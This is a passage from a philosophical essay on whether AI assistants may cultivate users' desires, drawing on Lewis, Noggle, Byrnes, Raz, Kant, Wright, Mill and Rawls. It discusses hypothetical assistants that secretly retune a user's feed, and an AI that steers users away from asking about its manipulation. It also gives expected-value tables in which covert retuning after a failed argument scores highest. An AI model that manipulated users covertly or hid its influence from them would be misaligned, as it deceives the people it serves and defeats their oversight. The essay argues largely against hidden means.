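The recruiting father acts like a poultry-keeper because he uses his son for a purpose he hides from him, whether or not the value is real. If the value is real, the son's view is correct by luck, but his father has treated him no better than if it were not.

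The sincere father, on the other hand, acts in the same way and for the same reasons whether he is right or wrong, and neither he nor his son may be able to tell which. If he is wrong, the boy may die for a mistake. That is a terrible harm, but the father is still not using his son as a poultry-keeper uses birds. Whether the value is real therefore affects what the son gains from the lesson. Lewis wanted objective value to explain whether the father is using the boy as well, but that depends on the father's sincerity.

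Lewis could reply that nobody can be sincere in this way without believing in objective value. But suppose a father loves Rome, would die for it, and wants his son to share a love that has given his own life meaning. He is also an anti-realist, who thinks that no fact independent of human attitudes makes Rome worth dying for. Lewis would have to class him with the poultry-keepers, but it is hard to see why, since the father has no hidden purpose and could tell his son everything he thinks, including his anti-realism. He cannot say that a son who does not love Rome has failed to see an objective value. Carlsmith concedes this loss of authority, but it falls well short of domination.

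Sincerity is awkward to apply to AI because it is unclear whether a language model believes what it teaches. We can still ask whether the people who train it are sincere. If a company has its tutor instil a love of reading only because keen readers renew their subscriptions, it is like the father who needs recruits, even if reading is good for children. Tomas might benefit from the lessons, but his parents could fairly complain that the company had hidden its reasons.

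### Whether a true belief excuses secret means

All four fathers talk to their sons. Suppose instead that a father puts a drug in his son's food that makes the boy love Rome. Even if the father is sincere and right about Rome, few people would call this teaching. Secretly retuning Mara's feed would be similar if music and friendship really are good for her and the assistant's developers sincerely think so.

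Philosophers disagree about what makes such influence manipulative. Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as an attempt to lead someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be. He considers whether to judge this by an objective standard, the target's standard or the influencer's, and chooses the influencer's by analogy with lying, since someone who says something false but believes it is not lying. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is therefore not manipulating his audience, although Noggle adds that the racist may be doing something worse than a hypocrite who only pretends to be racist. On this account, a sincere belief about the good is an equally good defence against the charge of manipulation whether it is true or false.

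Even so, sincerity would probably not clear Mara's assistant. Noggle holds that a person's desires should match her own beliefs about what she has reason to do. If the assistant makes her long for the violin while she still thinks her evenings are fine as they are, her desires no longer match her beliefs. But if she already thought that she ought to practise and could not face it, the same secret changes would bring her desires into line with her beliefs, and on Noggle's account they would seem to count as counselling. He allows that counselling can be wrong for other reasons, such as the counsellor's failure to respect a person's right to reject it.

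The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) also describes accounts that object more strongly to secrecy. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition covers the retuning no matter how good playing the violin is, but it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice. Massimo Renzo argues that you can manipulate someone into doing what she has reason to do, if you get her to do it for the wrong reason. On Renzo's account, Mara's assistant would have manipulated her into doing something good if she picked up her violin because recordings kept appearing in her feed, without understanding why music is worth her time.

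A realist has the best chance of defending secret means if manipulation requires an objectively faulty result, as some philosophers think, because a love of music is not a fault. But the plan works only if the assistant also leaves Mara with a false belief about why her feed has changed, and that is a fault on any standard. The fact that somebody has to choose what appears in the feed does not excuse the assistant. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He cannot avoid bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

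Lewis values the Tao because it binds teacher and pupil alike, and this also counts against secrecy. A pupil can appeal to the Tao against the teacher, as when a son tells his father that it is not seemly to die in an unjust war. But Mara has to know about a change before she can object to it. Lewis also weakens this protection by holding that only people already inside the Tao can criticise it, and that an outsider "does not know what is being discussed". An assistant that followed this principle could dismiss all Mara's objections as the result of a bad upbringing.

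### Counsel and manipulation

Designers may not be able to avoid these disputes by forbidding AI to manipulate people. Steven Byrnes (2026), who works on the safety of future AI whose motives would loosely resemble human ones, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that nobody knows how to state such a rule precisely. People's goals are often unsettled and easy to influence, so an AI meant to serve those goals could succeed by changing them, as Ana's assistant did. People tend to call this "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they do not.

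Byrnes thinks the intuitive distinction rests on a mistaken picture of free will. If a trickster lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we attribute the act to the trickster's will instead of Ahmed's, as though a will had no causes of its own. An AI that could predict people very well would see that all their desires have causes, and Byrnes fears that the idea of manipulation would then stop constraining it.

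Carlsmith's compatibilism suggests a reply. If Bob can be free even though his values have causes, we can distinguish manipulation from other influences by the kind of cause involved, without assuming an uncaused will. A commenter on Byrnes's post described deception as one agent communicating falsehoods or partial truths, and another forming mistaken beliefs and acting on them to the first agent's advantage. This works for Ahmed and the button, but it is less helpful if Mara's assistant tells her only relevant truths and chooses and times them so that she comes to want what it has planned.

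Byrnes considers several definitions that might cover such cases:

- An AI could avoid making a person's desires any different from what they would have been if it had done nothing. But a plain fact can change what someone wants, so this would rule out a great deal of ordinary information.
- Counsel could be whatever moves a person towards the conclusions she would reach with unlimited time to reflect. Byrnes takes this seriously, but doubts that such reflection has a definite result and does not know how to train an AI to aim at it.
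- An AI could inform people without aiming at any particular effect on what they want. Byrnes likes this idea but thinks it would make AI bad at explaining things. A good explainer cares whether the listener understands and keeps trying until she does, and what people believe affects what they want.

The objection to the last definition is especially awkward for a realist. An assistant can explain tendon injuries to Mara without trying to make her play the violin. But if friendship is good for her whether or not she wants it, an assistant might teach her this truth, and if she really comes to see it, she will probably want friends. It would then be hard to tell teaching her a fact from shaping her desire.

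Realists could define counsel as influence that moves people towards what is really good, and manipulation as influence that moves them away from it. The distinction would then rest on a fact, whereas Byrnes finds that it mostly reflects approval and disapproval. But this definition would also count the drug in the Roman boy's food as counsel. We can know what is good, and so where to lead someone, without knowing how we should lead them there.

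An AI could instead learn from people which kinds of influence they find acceptable, without relying on a definition. Byrnes offers no view on whether this would work for language models. He worries that the kind of AI he has in mind, if it had strong aims of its own, could gradually shift people's standards while telling itself that it was "providing helpful counsel". Noggle's test would not catch such a system, because the test relies on what the influencer sincerely thinks.

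Some commenters thought Byrnes was too pessimistic, since some cases are clear and people can consent to coaching or therapy. Another replied that a fair number of people who consent later feel that their coach or therapist manipulated them. Although some cases are hard, secretly retuning Mara's feed is not a borderline one. Byrnes says that people should ideally judge whether an influence is good before it happens, since a brainwashed person will be glad of it afterwards. Mara's assistant should therefore ask her before it tries to change what she wants, and it cannot justify the change by her later gratitude.

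One commenter suggested telling an AI to report anything it was doing that its user might consider manipulative. The AI might admit, for example, that it had been describing one possible future more attractively than the others, and the user could then tell it to stop. Another commenter replied that an AI that cared enough about the outcome might steer the user away from ever asking.

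## Autonomy as one of the objective goods

Someone who believes in objective goods can still defend the ban. She can agree that friendship and music would be good for Mara, the contented player of phone games, and add that it is also good for Mara to run her own life. On the simple definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, an autonomous person is directed by desires and considerations that are her own and not simply imposed from outside.

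An appeal to autonomy is probably a realist's best defence of the ban, since it does not rely on doubts about whether anyone knows what is good. But someone can count autonomy among the objective goods and still think that other goods outweigh it.

### Raz on being the author of one's life

The best-known perfectionist account of autonomy is in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz defended political freedom by appealing to a view of the good life, so textbooks call him a liberal perfectionist, though Finnis (2025), in *Joseph Raz*, recalls that Raz eventually distanced himself from the label.

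Raz describes an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". As Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains, this is a description of a whole life and how it came about. Raz also speaks of a capacity for autonomy, but he thinks the capacity is valuable only because using it is. It has three conditions:

1. The person has the necessary mental abilities, such as reasoning, planning and some self-awareness.
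2. She has an adequate range of options.
3. She is independent of coercion and manipulation.

Raz illustrates the second condition with a man in a pit, who can make only trivial choices, and a hounded woman, who can think only about how to stay alive. Neither is autonomous. To be adequate, options must also be varied enough for people to use the capacities they have an innate drive to use, such as moving and imagining. Ten thousand phone games would not meet this condition by themselves, but Mara probably does meet it, because she could also ring a friend or pick up her violin.

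Manipulation can violate the third condition without removing any options, because it subjects one person's will to another's. Suppose a power cut interrupts Mara's game for a week and she gradually returns to her music. Her assistant might have caused the same interruption on purpose. Raz holds that intentional interference of this kind always invades a person's autonomy, whereas a natural event that leaves her with the same choices need not.

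So far this supports the ban, at least on hidden means. But Raz also holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. The freedom to be cruel to animals, for example, contributes nothing of value to anyone's life. In his words, "Providing, preserving or protecting bad options does not enable one to enjoy valuable autonomy". A government that cares about autonomy therefore has no reason to keep worthless options available, and has a duty to maintain the conditions in which people can choose good ones.

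### What Raz would let a government do

Raz thinks governments may promote the good, but mostly without force. In *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), a chapter of the book, he combines perfectionism with a version of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says the law may coerce people only to prevent harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006), Raz's version allows coercion to prevent harm to others and sometimes to oneself, but never just because an act is immoral. So a government could subsidise concerts but could not fine people for staying at home with a game.

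An assistant that followed Raz could tell Mara about cheap concert tickets, help her find a teacher, and make arranging a dinner as easy as opening the game. Some of this would be cultivation, since the aim would be for her to want better things. The assistant could not secretly retune her feed, because that would violate the third condition.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that even subsidies can be manipulative. They change what people gain from each option, so people may choose for reasons unrelated to the option's merits. Waldron also found this insulting, because it "treats the agent as someone incapable of making independent moral decisions". According to Steven Wall's article on perfectionism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Sher replied that whatever a government does, it will shape people's preferences by non-rational means and give them incentives,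 so doing this on purpose does not reduce their autonomy any further.

Raz cannot accept Sher's reply in that form, because he thinks it matters whether an interference is intentional. He could say instead that a subsidy is public, unlike a secret change to Mara's feed. She can know her ticket is cheap because the city wants people to hear music, and take that into account when she decides whether to go.

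The limits on Raz's perfectionism may be weaker than he intended. George (1991), in *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, argues that the theory gives no principled reason to reject laws that enforce morality. If autonomy has value only in good pursuits, forcing someone out of a worthless one seems to destroy nothing valuable. Raz answered in part that criminal penalties are indiscriminate, since a prisoner loses good options along with bad ones. This is a fair point about prisons, but an AI might be able to weaken Mara's taste for one game and leave the rest of her life alone. Raz would then have to rely on his claim that manipulation wrongs her by subjecting her will to another's.

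Worthless options may also sometimes be necessary for autonomy. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues against Raz that some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range. Someone who practises the violin because nothing else is available has not chosen it in the same way as someone who could have spent the evening playing a game.

In *Anti-Perfectionisms and Autonomy*, Colburn (2010) proposes the firmer limit that a state may promote autonomy but no particular way of living. He imagines Anne, who thinks the only valuable thing in life is to play Bach's Cello Suites flawlessly, and Carol, who thinks it valuable to follow your parents' values, whatever they are. Anne's value is first-order because it specifies something to do, while Carol's is second-order because it refers to other judgements about what is valuable. Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what makes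 a life valuable and living by that decision, which makes it second-order too. A state can therefore promote autonomy without endorsing a first-order value such as Anne's.

An assistant that followed Colburn could ask Mara what she thinks a good week would contain and help her compare that with her last week, but it could not recommend the violin. This policy would avoid most disputes about the good life. But if Mara had no wish to examine her weeks and the assistant set out to give her that wish, it would be shaping her preferences, so even this cautious policy would break a total ban on doing so.

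### Kant and the ends of other people

For Kant, we must respect people's autonomy whether or not doing so makes their lives go better. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he argues that other people can force me to do things that serve an end, or aim, but cannot force me to have the end, because I have one only by making it mine. He concludes that nobody can have a duty to perfect another adult. Mara's assistant could fill her calendar with rehearsals, and might even make her long for the violin, but on Kant's view music would not be one of her ends until she adopted it.

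This argument is a weaker defence of the ban than it looks. If the assistant cannot perfect Mara, it has no duty to do so, but that doesn't mean it wrongs her by trying. If it could predict that she would adopt music as an end once she longed for it, it might be content to produce the longing and leave her to adopt the end herself. To explain why producing the longing in secret is wrong, a Kantian also needs the principle that we must not use people merely as means. That principle needs some interpretation here, since the assistant is acting for Mara's own good.

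Kant does recognise a negative duty towards other people's moral well-being, which is not to tempt them into doing things for which their conscience will later torment them. The makers of Mara's game may have violated this duty if they designed it to retain players who will deeply regret the lost years. Kant also speaks of the "bitter merit" of promoting people's true welfare when they do not recognise it. So he thought help could be worth giving even when it was unwelcome, though he was thinking of ungrateful people and not of a method for making them grateful.

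Raz's account adds some detail to the perfectionist reply that we can at least promote the conditions for other people's self-development. The assistant could keep Mara's Thursdays free, tell her that her old quartet needs a violinist and find someone to mend her bow, but she would still have to decide to play. This reply supports only some kinds of cultivation. If the assistant arranged her week so that all her other evenings were dull, it would be doing more than providing conditions.

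### Wright's alternative to serving preferences

The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright has applied Kant's idea to Stuart Russell's proposal. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) accepts that a machine should be uncertain about people's objectives and learn them by observation, but denies that it should understand those objectives as preferences over future lives. Wright wants machines to be compatible with "humanity" in Kant's sense of our capacity to act on moral reasons. In *Humanity Compatible AI*, Wright recommends that an AI interpret what people do as efforts to act autonomously.

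Wright's main example is a patient who knows a treatment would be best for her overall but refuses it because she is afraid of the pain. She already has the relevant information and is giving in to fear, but Wright argues that the economic theory behind Russell's proposal can only treat her refusal as a mistake that better information would correct. A machine that satisfies preferences might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. Wright thinks that if she strongly preferred not to be manipulated, the machine would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine.

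A Kantian machine would assume that the patient wants to be happy and needs the treatment for that, but it would not assume that she has chosen the treatment. It would respect her decision first and help her with her fear second. Wright objects that Russell's machine would reverse this order and value her choice only as a means to her overall good. Wright fears that, in the long run, powerful machines that treated people this way would undermine human dignity and leave us as "happy animals".

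Russell could reply that his machine is meant to learn all of a person's preferences, including those about how others treat her. A strong enough preference against manipulation would then protect her. Wright argues that her protection should not depend on how strong that preference is, and this seems right if an AI might be able to weaken it.

Wright's proposal does not ban all changes to a person's desires, because it allows helping someone overcome a fear, which changes what she wants to avoid. It also requires difficult judgements. Mara may be playing her game because she has thought about her evenings and likes them this way, or because she is too tired to do what she thinks she should. An assistant that interprets everything she does as an effort to act autonomously could decide that the game is a failed effort and that her real aim is music. It would then resemble the machine Wright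 criticises, which knows what the patient "really" wants. The assistant cannot tell from Mara's behaviour alone why she plays, but it can reduce this risk by asking her.

### Three roles for autonomy

Raz, Colburn and Kant give autonomy different kinds of importance, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that secretly retuning Mara's feed would certainly succeed, and that she would gain 6 units of good in friendship and music but lose 4 in autonomy. With open argument she would keep all her autonomy, but it would have only a 50% chance of bringing her the same 6 units, so its expected value is 3.

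First, autonomy may be one good among others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces the view that autonomy is a core part of well-being back at least to Mill. On this view, the assistant can add up the gains and losses. Secret retuning comes to 6 − 4 = +2, which is better than leaving Mara alone, so the theory permits it if those are the only two options.

Second, the other goods may depend on autonomy, so that friendship and music benefit Mara only if she has directed herself towards them. This is stricter than requiring her to endorse them, because an assistant might engineer her endorsement. On this view, the 6 units don't count and only the loss of autonomy remains, so the total is −4.

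Third, autonomy may be a constraint. The encyclopedia calls a similar position the "authority view", on which people are entitled to make their own choices about their own lives even when interference would benefit them more. If so, the assistant may not retune Mara's feed, regardless of how the goods add up.

Open argument passes all three tests. Even when autonomy is only one good among others, open argument is worth 3 and secret retuning is worth 2, so an assistant that had to choose one method would choose to argue. But if its arguments worked less than a third of the time, they would be worth less than 2, and retuning would be better.

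The assistant could also argue first and use retuning only if the argument failed. If retuning would still work, this plan has equal chances of +6 and +2, for an expected value of +4.

| Role of autonomy | Secret retuning | Open argument | Argument, then retuning if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good among others | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Condition on the other goods | −4 | +3 | +1 |
| Constraint | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden if the argument fails |

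So an assistant that treats autonomy as one good among others would do best to argue honestly and then go behind Mara's back if she disagreed. Her refusal would change only the method it used. Anyone who thinks she should be free to say no to an honest argument has to give autonomy one of the other two roles.

Raz's view doesn't fit neatly into any row. He thinks the value of autonomy depends on the value of what people do with it, which is almost the reverse of making other goods depend on autonomy. If the game is close to worthless, the autonomy Mara exercises in playing it may not be worth 4. If losing that autonomy subtracts only 1, secret retuning comes to +5. Raz could reply that authorship applies to her whole life, and that an assistant that secretly manages her evenings also damages her later, more valuable choices. But on his view, autonomy may protect people least when their pursuits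 are poor, which is when others are most tempted to improve them.

### Whether the game has already taken her autonomy

A defender of secret retuning can say that Mara has little autonomy to lose, because the game's makers may have designed its rewards and notifications to keep her playing. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about advertising. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger Crisp argued in 1987 that persuasive advertising is wrong because it fails to respect people's autonomy, while Robert Arrington thought it need not threaten autonomy. If the game has reduced Mara's autonomy by 3 units and retuning would restore them, the net loss falls from 4 to 1, and the total rises to +5.

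It is hard to tell whether the game has done this. On an influential account by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes fails this test, but Mara, who is content with her evenings, may pass it. Critics point out that outside influences may also have produced a person's wish to have a desire. The game could have made Mara content with being a player, just as the retuned feed could make her content with being a violinist.

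On John Christman's test, a desire is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from the process that caused it. The assistant could apply this test openly by showing Mara how the game's reward schedule works and asking whether she minds. If she does, it can offer to turn off the notifications. If she doesn't, the case for rescuing her is much weaker. The same test applies to the assistant's retuning, which it should expect her to mind if she found out. Sarah Buss doubts that people would always feel alienated in such cases, and some might be grateful for a benevolent deception. But the assistant cannot find out whether Mara is one of them without telling her about the retuning.

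Even if the game has undermined Mara's autonomy, restoring her autonomy requires only weakening the game's influence on her, for example by turning off the notifications with her agreement. Filling her feed with violin recordings would add a new influence.

### Manipulating once to prevent more

Treating autonomy as a good to promote can also justify violating it for the sake of autonomy itself. Suppose that three other games will manipulate Mara next year, each reducing her autonomy by 4 units. One secret adjustment now would also reduce it by 4 units, but would put her off all such games. An assistant that aims to maximize her autonomy should make the adjustment, even if it gives no weight to friendship or music, because she would lose 4 units instead of 12.

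A constraint would forbid the adjustment, but its defenders have to explain why it is wrong to manipulate someone once to prevent three similar manipulations. They can answer that the constraint limits how the assistant may treat Mara and does not tell it to minimise manipulation overall. Answering a reader's question about influencing desires, the philosopher Brink (2008) says many people think that we should care about how we treat others as well as about their welfare. This explanation is harder to accept when all the manipulations have the same victim, who might prefer one to three. But the assistant can ask her whether she does, or warn her about the games. An assistant that talks to her every day will seldom need to deceive her to protect her.

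Exceptions also raise a practical worry, because millions of copies of the assistant would follow the same rule, and each could find some future manipulation to protect its user from. Some defenders of the authority view allow interference when respecting a choice would be disastrous. That exception might let an assistant deceive someone to save her life, but it wouldn't cover deceiving her to stop her from spending too many evenings on a phone game.

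The objection shows that a realist can't justify a firm ban on manipulation just by putting autonomy on the list of goods. If autonomy is good, we have a reason to produce and protect it, and sometimes we can protect more of it by damaging some of it. The realist also needs a duty not to manipulate people that, like Ross's duty of fidelity, doesn't derive from how much good it produces.

### Valuing autonomy without realism

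An anti-realist can value autonomy as highly as a realist can. Jean-Paul Sartre denied that any values exist independently of human choice, and concluded that people are radically free and each person "is nothing else but what he makes of himself". Critics answer that this goes too far, because evolution may have given us a nature that partly determines our choices even if no god designed it. Sartre's freedom is also an odd basis for a ban on manipulation, since he thought everyone always has it. But other anti-realists can oppose secretly changing people's desires because they want people to run their own lives.

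If realism is true, Mara can say that a developer who gives no weight to her autonomy is mistaken about a fact. But she might be mistaken too, since autonomy may be worth much less than modern liberals believe. Some communitarian philosophers regard it as at best a Western value, and the encyclopedia lists Raz among the sources for doubts that it is valuable everywhere. If these doubts are right, a realist's appeal to autonomy may be a good argument for the ban in Mara's case but a poor one in a society that lives by other ideals.

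The case against secret retuning may not depend on autonomy. Burra imagines an art dealer who sells a fake Vermeer at the price of a real one. The buyer should clearly get his money back if the dealer lied, but this is much less clear if the dealer made an honest mistake and the buyer ignored expert advice, even though the buyer's false belief is the same in both cases. Burra concludes that the difference comes from duties of disclosure and care, which he thinks would exist even in a moral system that placed no weight on people directing their own lives.

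Burra also compares a boss who threatens to fire an employee for lateness with one who threatens to fire her unless she sleeps with him. The penalty is the same, but the second boss uses the power his job gives him for a purpose the job does not allow. Mara gave her assistant control of her feed so that it would show her things she might want to see. If it uses that control to remake her tastes, it abuses a power she gave it for something else, whether or not autonomy is an objective good.

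### Which forms of the ban survive

Autonomy does not justify the total ban. Open argument is compatible with autonomy in all three roles, and giving someone reasons is an ordinary way to help her direct herself. A total ban could even reduce Mara's autonomy, because her assistant would have to keep quiet about what she is missing while the makers of her game remained free to persuade her to keep playing.

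A ban on hidden means has much better support. It follows if autonomy is a constraint, and it holds in Mara's case if autonomy is a condition on the other goods. If autonomy is only one good among others, a developer could still adopt the ban as a policy, because an assistant's estimates of +6 and −4 may be wrong and Mara cannot correct estimates she never sees. But the case for the policy would then rest on the risk of error, so it would weaken as assistants became more accurate.

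A ban on non-rational means sounds similar but is much harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who can describe the same risk as a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the first. The surgeon could state both figures, but one would still have to come first. Music is a harder case. If a concert changed Mara's mind, it would not be by argument, so a strict ban would forbid the assistant to suggest one. It would be odd to forbid this to protect her autonomy if she knows why she is going.

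Such a ban might also permit too much. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) questions the common view among philosophers that manipulation has to bypass or subvert a person's reason. If he is right, an assistant could manipulate Mara while giving her only good reasons. Designers would do better to ask whether she knows what the assistant is trying to change, how and why, and whether she can stop it.

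The strictest remaining version forbids any change that the person has not invited. It would protect Mara from an assistant that brought up the violin every evening. In the calculation above, open argument did not reduce her autonomy. That assumption is reasonable for one conversation but not for the fiftieth, when she may give in just to end the discussion. Yet the ban would also rule out the first conversation, and people cannot invite help with something that has never occurred to them. Raz's condition of independence does not require so strict a ban, since mentioning to Mara that her old quartet needs a violinist does not subject her will to anyone else's.

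The better rule is that the assistant may raise the subject openly but needs Mara's agreement to pursue it. If she says she would rather play her game, the assistant should drop the matter until she brings it up or something relevant changes, such as an invitation from the quartet.

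## Errors about the good and the authority to act on a view of it

Mara's assistant could get her agreement before trying to change what she wants and still be wrong about what is good for her. If moral realism is true, even a sincere and confident teacher can make this mistake, and every pupil can come to share it. A teacher who is right still needs the authority to act, just as a neighbour who correctly thinks that you drink too much has no right to empty your cupboards. So someone can accept that there are truths about the good life and still object that an AI cultivating desires might be wrong about them or lack the authority to act on them.

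### Mill's experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that because people are fallible, society should allow "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions. He gave three reasons why a person should not simply adopt what others have concluded about how to live. Their experience may be too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Their conclusion may be correct but not suit her. And even if it suits her, following a custom only because it is the custom does nothing to develop her own judgement.

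Believers in objective value have a particular reason to accept the first two points. If there are facts about which lives are good, people who live in unusual ways provide evidence about those facts, and others can follow their example or avoid their mistakes. Steven Wall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suspects that Mill overstated his case, because a law against a dangerous drug might save many people from ruin while slightly limiting the individuality of a few. He may be right, but the evidence that the drug ruins people came from people who took it.

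Mill thought human error tolerable because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. A mistaken lesson about what to want can interfere with this correction. If the assistant tells Mara the wrong time for a bus, she misses the bus and stops trusting the timetable. If it wrongly teaches her that solitude is the best life, and the lesson succeeds, she stops missing company. That feeling might have helped her recognize the mistake, so she loses both the evidence of the mistake and the wish to correct it.

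This is mainly a problem for people who believe in objective goods, since on the simplest preference-satisfaction theory Mara loses nothing from the lesson as long as she gets what she now wants.

### Ten years with a mistaken lesson

Suppose the assistant thinks Mara should want to give up her game for the violin, and that this view has a 0.7 chance of being right. If it is right, the change brings her 2 more units of good a year than leaving her alone would. If it is wrong, because the game was giving her rest she badly needed, she loses 5 a year.

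Over ten years, the expected gain is 0.7 × 2 × 10 = 14. If an error would last all ten years, the expected loss is 0.3 × 5 × 10 = 15, and the expected total is 14 − 15 = −1. If Mara would catch the error after two years and the loss would then stop, the expected loss is 0.3 × 5 × 2 = 3, and the expected total is 14 − 3 = +11, even though the assistant is no more likely to be right.

| Chance that the view is right | Error lasts ten years | Mara catches it after two |
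|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 − 30 = −22 | 8 − 6 = +2 |
| 0.7 | 14 − 15 = −1 | 14 − 3 = +11 |
| 0.9 | 18 − 5 = +13 | 18 − 1 = +17 |

The assistant needs to be right more than five times in seven for the lesson to be worth giving if its errors last, but only one time in three if Mara catches them after two years. A developer could therefore improve the result by making the assistant wiser or by making its mistakes easier to find. The second may be more manageable, since there is no agreed test for wisdom about the good life.

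If Mara can reject the lesson, she may also reject it when it is right. Suppose she gives up the violin after two years in a quarter of the cases where the assistant is right. In those cases she gains 4 units instead of 20. This lowers the expected total by 0.7 × 0.25 × 16 = 2.8, from +11 to +8.2, which is still far better than −1.

The example does not prove that cultivation needs a means of correction, because with other numbers the lesson might be worth giving even if errors lasted. But it does count against the common defence that hidden influence works more reliably than argument, since an influence that reliably changes Mara's desires changes them even when the assistant is wrong.

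### One teacher for millions

Suppose a million people each learn what to want from a different teacher, and each teacher has a 70 per cent chance of being right. About 700,000 people learn something true and 300,000 something false, and they can compare their lives. If one AI system with the same chance of being right teaches all of them the same thing, there is a 30 per cent chance that all million learn something false. Each person's chance of learning something true is the same in both cases, but if the AI system is wrong, she can't compare her life with the lives of people who learned something else, so the mistake is likely to last longer.

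Agreement among the pupils would be weak evidence that they are right. In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2014) discusses the argument that a majority of voters is almost certain to be right if each voter is more likely than not to be right. The argument works only if people judge independently, and he doubts that they do when most get their information from the same few media sources. If each person has a 70 per cent chance of being right and judges independently, the majority in a group of three is right about 78 per cent of the time, and in a group of eleven about 92 per cent. If all eleven take their view from the same assistant, the majority is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

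Mill had a similar worry about schools. He wanted the state to require education but not to provide all of it, because a general state education would be "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He accepted state schools only as one experiment among many competing ones. AI assistants could offer more variety than such schools, since one model can recommend the violin to Mara and gardening to her brother. But varied recommendations can still share a mistake. If the model undervalues religious devotion, for example, it may recommend a wide range of hobbies to a million people without steering any of them towards prayer.

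### The risk of leaving desires alone

A defender of cultivation can reply that an assistant may also be making a mistake by saying nothing. If the violin is better for Mara, she loses 20 units over ten years of silence. Amartya Sen's example of the widows after the Bengal famine suggests that people can be badly wrong about their own condition even if no one deliberately taught them to be. A rule that every assistant must leave its users' tastes alone would also apply to millions of people, so a mistake in the rule would affect them all.

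The reply is correct and is a good argument against the total ban, but it is less persuasive as a defence of cultivation by whatever means work. If the assistant keeps quiet, Mara may still hear from a friend or grow bored with the game. An open conversation reduces both risks, because it gives her the assistant's view and leaves her able to reject it.

### Neutrality between views of the good life

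Many liberal philosophers think that even an authority that is right about the good should not act on its view, because reasonable people disagree with it. This is the principle of neutrality, which has several versions. According to Wall's encyclopedia article, some philosophers would allow a state to promote the good if the people subject to it consent, and others if there is a consensus in society. In a third version, the state must not justify its actions by appealing to a view of the good that is open to reasonable disagreement.

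The American philosopher John Rawls explained how such disagreement can arise without anyone being stupid or selfish. Mang's *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism* sets out the causes, which Rawls called the burdens of judgment. The evidence is complex, people weigh the same considerations differently, and moral concepts are vague in hard cases. People have also learned different things from their lives, both sides of a question often have something in their favor, and people who must choose between values they cherish find it hard to rank them. There could still be a truth about the good life. Rawls's point was that citizens who use political power owe one another a justification that others can reasonably accept.

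Rawls applied this mainly to the constitution and basic questions of justice. Gerald Gaus went further. As Mang (2013) explains in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, Gaus thought a law is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it. Most people value health, but they disagree about how much pleasure to give up for it, so even laws against smoking fail this test. Mara and her assistant might disagree in the same way. She could accept that friendship and enjoyment are both good but give more weight to enjoyment.

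Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher who defends Rawls's approach, rejects perfectionism even when it involves no force. According to Colburn's *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism* (2012), Quong holds that liberalism need not rest on an ideal of a worthwhile life, and that a liberal state should not encourage any way of life on the grounds that it is inherently better. He objects partly because such encouragement treats some citizens as less than fully able to form and revise a view of the good, and so denies them equal status. By this argument, a government assistant that nudged Mara towards the violin would insult her even if the violin were better for her.

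### Justice is contested too

People also disagree about questions of justice, such as taxes, punishment and the rights of immigrants, at least as bitterly as they disagree about the value of opera. Yet Rawls and Quong allow the state to enforce a view of justice on citizens who reject it. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* describes the resulting dilemma. If reasonable disagreement makes the use of power illegitimate, hardly any state action is legitimate. If it does not, the state may act on views of the good as well.

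Quong answers that the two kinds of disagreement differ. He is concerned with citizens who already accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people. If two such citizens disagree about an inheritance tax, both can appeal to fairness, and the one who loses the vote can recognise the reason for the law even though she thinks the law is mistaken. Quong calls this a justificatory disagreement. If they disagree about whether a life of prayer is better than a life of music, they may share no premises, which makes the disagreement foundational. A state that took sides would use power over one of them for a reason she has no grounds to accept.

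Some critics of this answer argue that many disagreements about justice are foundational too. McDevitt (2016), who also opposes perfectionism, objects in *An Argument for Anti-Perfectionism* that Quong has to rely on an idealised picture of citizens. *A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* adds that people can reasonably reject the commitment to reciprocity that is supposed to provide the shared premises. The answer does seem to depend on counting people as citizens, for this purpose, only if they already agree about the basics of justice.

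The other argument is that many disagreements about the good are not foundational. Mang defends a "moderate perfectionism", on which the state may appeal to separate, widely accepted judgements about the good life without adopting a whole philosophy or religion. Examples are that close relationships, aesthetic experience and courage contribute to a good life. In the 2013 paper he says these judgements hold for "most, if not all" people, since a hermit might do without friends and a rock musician might do his best work on drugs. This qualification makes the judgements easier to accept but less useful to an assistant. A city can fund concerts because music is good for most people, but Mara's assistant has to know whether it is good for her.

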